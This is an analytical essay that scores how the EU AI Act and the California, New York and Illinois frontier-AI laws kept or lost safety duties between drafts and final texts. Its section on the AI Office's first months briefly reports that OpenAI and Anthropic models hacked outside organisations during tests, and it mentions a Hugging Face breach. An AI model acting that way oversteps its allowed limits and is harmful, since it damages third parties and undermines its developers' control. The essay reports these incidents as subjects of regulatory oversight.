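The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models gained some duties during negotiations and lost others, so they show how to weigh additions against deletions. According to the official summary *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The legal blog Inside Privacy called the duties for developers of "foundation models" perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Parliament, the Commission and the national governments then negotiated the final Act, which became law in 2024 and calls these models "general-purpose AI models".

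### What changed between the two texts

The duties Parliament proposed are in Article 28b of its position, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). In the final law, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), Articles 51 to 56 set out the duties, Articles 88 to 94 cover supervision and Article 101 covers fines. In the table, "added to" means the final Act strengthened something Parliament's text already contained.

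| Provision | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reduce foreseeable risks, run a quality management system, register the model | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Weakened (quality management and registration deleted) |
| Pre-release testing | Extensive testing during design and development | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Kept |
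| Third-party audit | Independent experts as one suggested way to test | No duty, but the Commission can appoint independent experts | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | None for foundation models | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | EU whistleblower directive applies | EU whistleblower directive applies | Kept |
| Security | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Added to |
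| Release block | Developer must comply before release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Added to |
| Enforcement | National authorities, fines up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Commission's AI Office, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Added to |
| Coverage | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk, for the safety duties | Weakened |

Parliament's version of Article 28b called for independent experts but did not require them. It mentions them twice, once for reducing risks and once for evaluating the model, but both times only as an example after the words "such as". A developer could have used some other "appropriate" method instead.

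In November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the negotiations among governments, proposed that internal or qualified external red teams should test "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses. The final Act requires adversarial testing, and according to a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, the testers can still be internal or independent.

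The Act does give independent experts another role, since Article 92 lets the Commission appoint them to evaluate a model. They work for the regulator, and the Gujarat experiment suggests this would make them more honest than auditors whom the company pays. But they examine a model only when the Commission decides to investigate it, whereas a developer following Parliament's suggestion would have brought them in for every model.

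The change in coverage is larger. Article 28b applied to every foundation model, including those released free under open-source licences. The final Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things, but it applies the safety duties only to models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

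The Act also lost some duties for open-source models. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (December 2023) exempted many of these models from most of the rules. The final Act exempts many of them from documentation duties, but all the safety duties still apply to those with systemic risk.

Parliament's text required no reports of incidents involving foundation models. The final Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures, but sets no deadline in days. It also makes cybersecurity a separate duty. Parliament's Article 28b listed it among design goals such as predictability and interpretability, and didn't mention the data centres where someone might steal a model.

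Under Parliament's text, developers would have kept their documentation ready for national authorities, and the AI Office would mostly have monitored and coordinated. The final Act instead gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Each text caps fines at the higher of its two figures. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum rises from €400 million in Parliament's text to €600 million in the final Act.

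### How to count an added duty

Weighted retention doesn't count additions such as the new duty to report incidents, so the right measure here is the value of the final text divided by the value of the draft.

Suppose a draft has two duties that each prevent 5 units of harm. The legislature deletes one and adds a new one that prevents 8 units. Weighted retention is 50%, but the final law prevents 13 units and the draft 10, so the final law has 130% of the draft's value.

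For a longer list of duties, let aᵢ be the value of a well-drafted version of duty i. Let dᵢ be the strength of that duty in the draft and fᵢ its strength in the final text, both from 0 to 1. Then

relative value = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …) / (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)

The two illustrative sets of weights for misuse and loss of control can serve as the values of a, since they were set on the assumption that the duties are well drafted. The measure works badly if the draft would prevent almost no harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate duties for foundation models, so dividing by its value would produce an enormous or infinite figure. An analyst who uses that proposal as the baseline should report the difference in harm prevented instead.

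### Scoring the duties

The scores below are judgements about the wording of each text, assuming that both texts cover the model and are enforced equally well. A duty would score 100% if a careful drafter could not make it any stronger.

| Duty | Parliament | Final Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 60% | 50% | Final Act drops quality management and registration |
| Pre-release testing | 70% | 70% | Final Act names adversarial testing but is vaguer about timing |
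| Third-party audit | 30% | 20% | Outside experts are optional in one text and occasional in the other |
| Incident reporting | 0% | 60% | New duty, but with no fixed deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | 60% | 60% | Same directive |
| Security | 40% | 80% | Separate duty that includes physical infrastructure |
| Release block | 30% | 60% | Regulator can withdraw a model, though usually after release |

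The next table gives the results for the duties alone. The first row ignores everything the final Act added, and the second includes it.

| Measure | Equal weights | Misuse weights | Loss-of-control weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted retention | 93% | 94% | 90% |
| Relative value | 138% | 130% | 126% |

With equal weights, for example, Parliament's scores add up to 2.9 and the final Act's to 4.0, or 138% of Parliament's total. The final duties score higher under every set of weights, mostly because of incident reporting, security and the power to withdraw a model.

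The three items dropped from the main list in Article 28b (data governance, quality management and registration) would probably have prevented less catastrophic harm than the final Act's additions will. They would still have been useful, especially a public register of models. The final Act has no equivalent duty for any of the three, although developers must still document their data. A clause count would make the final Act look weaker, because it keeps only four of the list's seven items, or 57%.

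The result for loss of control depends on how to read "such as" in Parliament's draft. If regulators had treated independent experts as compulsory, the draft might deserve 80% for third-party audits instead of 30%. The final Act's value relative to the draft would then fall to 118% with equal weights, 112% with misuse weights and 96% with loss-of-control weights. Its duties would therefore be slightly weaker than the draft's against loss of control, instead of stronger.

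### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The omnibus postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. But it did not change Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 or 101, so the duties, powers and fines for general-purpose models are the same as in 2024.

Under the omnibus, the Commission can no longer approve the Code of Practice through a formal implementing act. It instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and developers can still rely on a code that passes. This change probably makes little difference to risk, because such codes have limited legal effect, according to the omnibus.

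The omnibus also requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources. It sets no staffing level and leaves funding to the EU's budget procedure, so the clause may help the Office argue for money but doesn't guarantee any.

In a larger change, the AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot sold by the developer that trained the underlying model. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff and order the company to keep documents. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

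The Office has no such power to enter premises under the rules for models. But the omnibus lets it use what it learns from inspecting a system for any purpose under the AI Act, which appears to include enforcing the duties on the underlying model. An inspection of a chatbot could therefore expose poor testing of the model. The effect may be modest for now, because the main duties on high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 or August 2028, and the leading American developers do much of their work outside the EU, where the inspectors can't go.

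### The AI Office's first four months

The Office's powers over models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A company that refuses access to its model can also face a fine. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

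Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission announced that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked outside organisations during tests. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

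Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Commission can argue that it does, because Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its use. This argument is strongest for models that the company later releases.

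Parliament's text might not have solved this problem. It required developers to reduce risks throughout development, but they had to comply only before putting the model on the market or into service. Neither text was written for a model that causes harm during a test and never becomes a product.

The duty to report incidents has had a mixed start. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. OpenAI also filed no formal report about a later security incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

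Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Whether that is enough depends partly on how many models the law covers. If developers released 60 models with systemic risk each year, the unit could spend about seven months of one person's time on each. If it had to supervise 600 foundation models a year, as it might have under Parliament's broader coverage, it would have about three weeks for each. The narrower law therefore gives a small team a better chance of examining the most dangerous models properly.

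Parliament would have given most of that work to national authorities, and there is some evidence that they would have been slow. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervising AI systems, according to 高, although the deadline was the previous August. Even a team of 36, split among the 27 member states, would be little more than one person per country. A few large countries might have built good teams, but a developer could have based its European operations elsewhere.

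### Adding enforcement and coverage

The final Act has an advantage in enforcement, but its size is uncertain. Suppose national authorities would have achieved 50% of the duties' potential benefit and the AI Office will achieve 60%. The assumed gap is small because the Office has few evaluators and has not yet fined anyone under these rules. These figures exclude the power to withdraw a model because the scores for the release block already include it.

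Suppose Parliament's text would have covered 95% of the expected harm from released models and the final Act covers 80%. The 15-point difference comes from smaller models that the Commission doesn't designate. The table applies the two adjustments in turn.

| Step | Equal weights | Misuse weights | Loss-of-control weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties alone | 138% | 130% | 126% |
| With enforcement (50% to 60%) | 166% | 156% | 151% |
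| With enforcement and coverage (95% to 80%) | 139% | 132% | 127% |

Better enforcement and narrower coverage almost cancel out, and the final Act remains about a third stronger than Parliament's text. But other reasonable assumptions lead to very different results. Each row below changes only the assumption named.

| Assumption | Equal weights | Misuse weights | Loss-of-control weights |
|---|---|---|---|
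| Central estimate | 139% | 132% | 127% |
| Parliament's text makes independent experts compulsory | 119% | 113% | 97% |
| Companies report few incidents (score of 10%, not 60%) | 122% | 120% | 108% |
| Smaller models are more dangerous (final coverage of 55%) | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| AI Office enforces weakly (40%) | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| Both of the previous two | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| National authorities would have enforced weakly (30%) | 232% | 220% | 212% |

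The choice of weights matters much less here than coverage and enforcement. Results within a row differ by at most 22 points, while the rows range from about 60% to more than 200%. An analyst with limited time should therefore study how the AI Office works and where dangerous models come from before asking a panel to refine the weights.

### Which text is stronger against catastrophe

The best reason to think the final Act is weaker than Parliament's text is that dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Parliament's text would have required developers of smaller models to test them and reduce their risks, while the final Act may require little more than documentation. Using the central enforcement figures, the final Act is weaker than Parliament's text if its coverage is below 57% with equal weights, 61% with misuse weights or 63% with loss-of-control weights.

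The Commission could prevent some of this loss by designating smaller models or changing the threshold, but only if it notices the danger. Parliament's text would have covered those models automatically. But many small developers would probably have complied poorly with Article 28b, since no regulator could have examined them all. In that case, the broader coverage would have prevented less harm than the calculation suggests.

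Supporters of the final Act can point out that it addresses risks after a model's release as well as before. Parliament's version relied heavily on developers to find and fix problems themselves. If they failed, Article 28b neither required them to report the resulting incident nor gave regulators the power to recall the model. The final Act does both, and an incident report could give the AI Office the evidence it needs to withdraw a model. The calculation adds the values of the two provisions separately, so it may understate their combined effect.

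The same dependence could weaken the Act if companies rarely report incidents, because the Office will then have less reason to use its other powers and may not know when to use them. The row for low reporting reduces only the value of the reporting duty, so the true loss would be larger.

Political will is the hardest part to estimate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, which suggests that the groups don't take it for granted. If the Office opens investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and obtains real changes in how they test models, 60% may be too low. If it accepts that the research exemption covers the incidents, the Act will do less about loss of control inside companies than the scores assume.

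On balance, the final Act is probably stronger against catastrophic risk, at least for the next few years. The most capable models still account for much of the danger, and one regulator can supervise a few developers more easily than 27 authorities could supervise many. This advantage could disappear if smaller models become dangerous and the Commission leaves them out.

These weights don't measure the other harms Parliament wanted to prevent. Article 28b would have required developers of models of any size to reduce risks to fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to check their data for bias. Someone concerned mainly with discrimination could reasonably prefer Parliament's text, even if they agree that the final Act does more to prevent a catastrophe.

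## California, New York and Illinois reassessed

The EU's negotiators added several safety duties to their law, but lawmakers in California and New York mostly removed duties from theirs. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. Illinois came last, and its SB 315 contains an audit duty that lawmakers had removed from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

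### SB 1047's last concessions

In June 2024 SB 1047 contained all seven groups of duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. A new Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, or 30% for later violations.

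Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes the main changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing agency took over three of its jobs: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.
- The Attorney General could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
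- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- Rules for auditors became binding, and auditors could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting what they found.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions.

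All seven groups of duties survived the amendments, so counting clauses would give the bill a score of 100%. The amendments weakened enforcement much more. If a model cost $1 billion to develop, and the Attorney General would detect and punish one in five skipped safety tests, the expected fine for a first offence before the amendments was up to $20 million. If only one skipped test in fifty causes harm or an imminent risk, the expected fine under the amended bill is at most $2 million, even if the Attorney General wins every such case.

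Calvin argues that the narrower penalties still protect the public and that the agency kept the division's most important work. Critics accused the technology lobby of gutting enforcement. The critics have the better case on fines, but the new auditor rules were an improvement, and the bill remained far stronger than anything California has enacted since.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, so its retention is zero under any weights. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection to the bill's coverage also applies to SB 53, which likewise covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

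The concessions made sense only if they raised the bill's chance of being signed enough to offset the value they removed. If they removed a fifth of its value, that chance had to rise by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to above 50%.

### What SB 53 lost in the summer of 2025

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025. The committee argued that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification". It also cited the RAISE Act as a precedent, although New York's legislature had removed the audit from that bill before passing it in June. The California audits would have begun in 2030, to give the auditing profession time to grow.

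| Duty | July 2025 text | Signed law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Detailed protocol, including whether the developer can shut a model down | Less detail, but an explicit duty to comply | Mixed |
| Pre-release testing | Publish results, reasoning and limitations | Publish summaries | Weakened |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2030 | Only disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Deleted |
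| Incident reporting | Theft of a model counts even if nobody is hurt | Theft counts only if it causes death or injury | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks | Weakened |
| Security | Describe cybersecurity practices | Describe cybersecurity practices | Kept |
| Release block | None | None | None |

In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the changes answered opponents' concerns and narrowed the bill in "several significant ways". Besides the losses in the table, the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill no longer let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they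 used internally, and instead had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which was less serious than it sounds. In the July version of the bill, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An unknowing violation that created no such risk, such as publishing a report late, carried a fine of at most $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct a first violation of this kind. The signed law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, which lowers the limit for the worst repeat offenders but raises it for ordinary breaches.

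Some duties now apply to more developers. The July version required only large developers to report incidents, but the signed law requires reports from every developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) also includes an explicit duty to comply with the framework. This is useful because a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it clearly breaks the law, even if it has made no false statement.

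Wiener still described the bill as a way for California to lead on responsible AI practices. Anthropic supported it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed even the September version.

### What New York changed after passing the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

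The table compares the June text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | June 2025 text | Amended law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Written protocol, plus appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Framework the developer must follow, but no separate duty to have safeguards | Weakened |
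| Pre-release testing | Keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish summaries | Weakened |
| Third-party audit | None | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Slight gain |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours; thefts and failed controls count if they show a greater risk of critical harm | 72 hours; California's narrower definition | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | None |
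| Security | Reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers | Describe cybersecurity practices | Weakened |
| Release block | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Deleted |
| Enforcement | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; new oversight office | Mixed |

The lost release ban would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, because the June text defined "deploy" to include internal use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that considered a model too dangerous to sell could not have used it to write the company's software.

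The Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop a violation. This mattered because a $10 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and a court order works even when a fine is too low to deter.

Lowering the maximum fine matters more for inexpensive duties. Suppose a company could save $500,000 by not preparing a report. If the maximum fine is $10 million, a 5% chance of having to pay it is enough to make the report worthwhile. If the maximum is $1 million, the chance has to be 50%.

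The new office in the Department of Financial Services could make up for some of this loss. It can write rules, require additional reports and charge large developers for its costs. Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, though the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The office can't restore the release ban, but it may make violations easier to detect. The June text would have sent reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, but it provided no specialised office or dedicated funding.

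MultiState summarises the outcome as California's text with several important parts of RAISE preserved. The 72-hour deadline is one of them, but it now applies to far fewer incidents.

### Illinois's audit mandate

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of its other provisions follow California's and New York's laws, so the audit requirement is its main addition.

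The Illinois Senate approved the bill 52 to 5, eight days after its announcement. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to build a "de facto" national standard from matching state laws, while advocates called the bill only a first step.

The audits begin in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois's duty to have a safety framework also begins that year, while its whistleblower protections start in 2027. Delaying the framework duty loses little risk reduction because California already requires large developers to have a framework. Delaying the audits loses more, since neither California nor New York requires them.

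The version the Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains several rules on independence:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor's pay may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.
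- The auditor must see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents.
- The report must name the people who carried out the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois adopted none of the four changes tested in Gujarat. The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

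California's abandoned audit was stronger than Illinois's in two respects. The auditor would have reported any part of a company's protocol that was too vague to check, and would have sent a summary directly to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the developer can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material before publishing the report, and the state sees only the redacted version, even if it asks for more.

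The audit also covers only the section of the bill on frameworks and published risk information. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for incidents that the company failed to report. Hospitals' records suggest that an outside check might find the most by looking for these unreported incidents.

An Illinois audit could still help California and New York enforce their laws. If a company uses one framework nationally, a published finding that it broke its own rules would be evidence for prosecutors in both states. SB 53 currently gives California few ways to discover such a breach.

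### Early evidence from California

SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months, but it keeps much of the evidence about compliance confidential. Developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports or the summaries.

The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. The state's Attorney General must publish a similar report on whistleblowers. Both reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so readers may not be able to tell which companies comply. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

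A low number of reported incidents could mean that models rarely cause serious harm, that companies don't report it, or that the definition excludes most of the events that matter.

The Hugging Face breach supports the last explanation in at least one case, since a California official said the breach did not meet the threshold for a report. The July 2025 text of SB 53 might have covered it, because that text had two provisions that the signed law lacks. It counted a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, and it applied to all of a large developer's general-purpose models.

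The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act might also have required a report. Its reporting duty covered a critical failure of a developer's controls if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Without the amendments, the law would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report if the model exceeded the law's compute and cost thresholds.

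One case can't establish how often the definitions matter, but this one shows that the amendments removed an early warning of the kind reporting duties are meant to provide. The narrower definitions therefore count as a large loss in the scores below.

### Scoring SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The scores follow the same rule as those for the EU AI Act, and leave enforcement, coverage and start dates aside.

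| Duty | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Pre-release testing | 40% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Third-party audit | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Incident reporting | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Whistleblower protection | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Security | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Release block | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

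The July text of SB 53 contained six of the seven duties, and five survived. The June text of RAISE contained five, and four survived. Weakened duties count as surviving in the clause count. Weighted retention uses equal weights and the two illustrative threat sets.

| Measure | Equal weights | Misuse weights | Loss-of-control weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, clause count | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| SB 53, weighted retention | 67% | 65% | 62% |
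| RAISE, clause count | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| RAISE, weighted retention | 50% | 46% | 57% |
| RAISE, relative value including additions | 53% | 49% | 64% |

SB 53 and RAISE look almost equally intact by clause count. Both have much lower weighted retention, mainly because the legislatures weakened many of the duties they kept. RAISE lost a larger share of its value than SB 53 under equal weights and misuse weights. The two are close under loss-of-control weights, and RAISE moves slightly ahead if the calculation includes its new disclosure about outside evaluators.

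SB 53's figures apply only from 2030, when the audits in its July text would have started. Until then, the July text required no audit either, and the signed law keeps 76% of that text's value under all three sets of weights. An analyst who expects Congress or California to replace the law within four years should give the lost audit almost no weight.

### How heavy the audit and the release ban must be

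Let x be the share of the July text's value that came from third-party audits. The signed law keeps about 20% of that share, through the disclosure about evaluators, and about 75% of everything else:

W = 0.2x + 0.75(1 − x)

SB 53 keeps less than half of its value only if the audit's share, x, is above 45%. That share is 15% under equal weights, 19% under misuse weights and 23% under loss-of-control weights, so the law keeps more than half under each set. Even if the audit were worthless, the law would keep only 75%, less than the 83% given by the clause count. The count therefore overstates how much of its value the law keeps, however much audits matter.

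The committee's argument for audits points to a possible flaw in this calculation. If companies follow their frameworks only when an auditor checks them, deleting the audit duty weakens the framework duty too. But even if the framework duty loses half its value, SB 53 keeps between 54% and 58%.

The result for RAISE is less stable. The amended law keeps nothing of the release ban and about 62% of the other duties. If the ban's share of the June text's value is y, then

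W = 0.62(1 − y)

and retention falls below half when y is above about 19%. The ban's share is 19% under equal weights, 25% under misuse weights and 8% under loss-of-control weights. Whether New York lost more than half of the bill's value therefore depends on the threat.

The 8% figure is probably too low. The loss-of-control weights are based on the assumption that a release block rarely reaches models inside the company, but New York's ban did reach them. If the ban's value against loss of control were four times as high, its share would be 26% and the law would keep only 46%.

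Hochul's objection supports lowering the ban's score instead. "Unreasonable risk" is hard to prove without agreed tests, and companies could have spent years disputing it in court. If vagueness reduced the ban's score from 60% to 20%, the amended law would keep between 55% and 60% under every set of weights. The main disagreement about RAISE is therefore whether a broadly worded ban would have stopped any dangerous model.

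New York's new office could compensate for the weaker duties only if it made enforcement much more effective. With equal weights, and counting the provisions the amendments added, enforcement would have to be 1.9 times as effective as under the June text to prevent as much harm. The figure is 2.0 with misuse weights and 1.6 with loss-of-control weights. If the June text would have prevented 40% of the harm its duties could prevent, the amended law would have to prevent between 63% and 82% of the harm its own duties could. That seems unlikely with fines a tenth as large, even if the office is much better at finding violations.

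### Who weakened the RAISE Act

These results use the June 2025 text as the starting point. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also required annual independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The fine for a first violation could reach 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum was $50 million in March, $10 million in June and $1 million after the amendments.

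If the March text of RAISE scores 60% for audits, 80% for whistleblower protection and the same as the June text for the rest, the final law keeps 37% of the March text's value with equal weights, 39% with misuse weights and 35% with loss-of-control weights.

The starting point also affects who bears responsibility. Measured from the March text with misuse weights, about a third of the total loss happened before the legislature passed the bill in June, and the rest came from the amendments negotiated with Hochul. With loss-of-control weights, about 70% happened before June, because audits and whistleblower protection matter more against that threat. Measured from the June text, the whole loss came from the amendments negotiated with Hochul.

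### What the three states require together

A large developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty. From 2028, that will mean Illinois's audit, whistleblower protection in California and Illinois, and a 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois. If Illinois's audit scores 50%, the same as the one California dropped, the combined duties provide about 82% of the value of SB 53's July text under all three sets of weights. Illinois has restored much of what California gave up. If audits are nearly worthless because companies would choose and pay the auditor, the figure falls only to 79%, since this would be true under both texts.

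The combined duties have 84% of the value of New York's June text with equal weights and 68% with misuse weights, because no state has replaced the release ban. With loss-of-control weights they have 123%, because of the audit and whistleblower protection. If the ban is again counted as four times as valuable against loss of control because it also covers internal use, the two are about equal.
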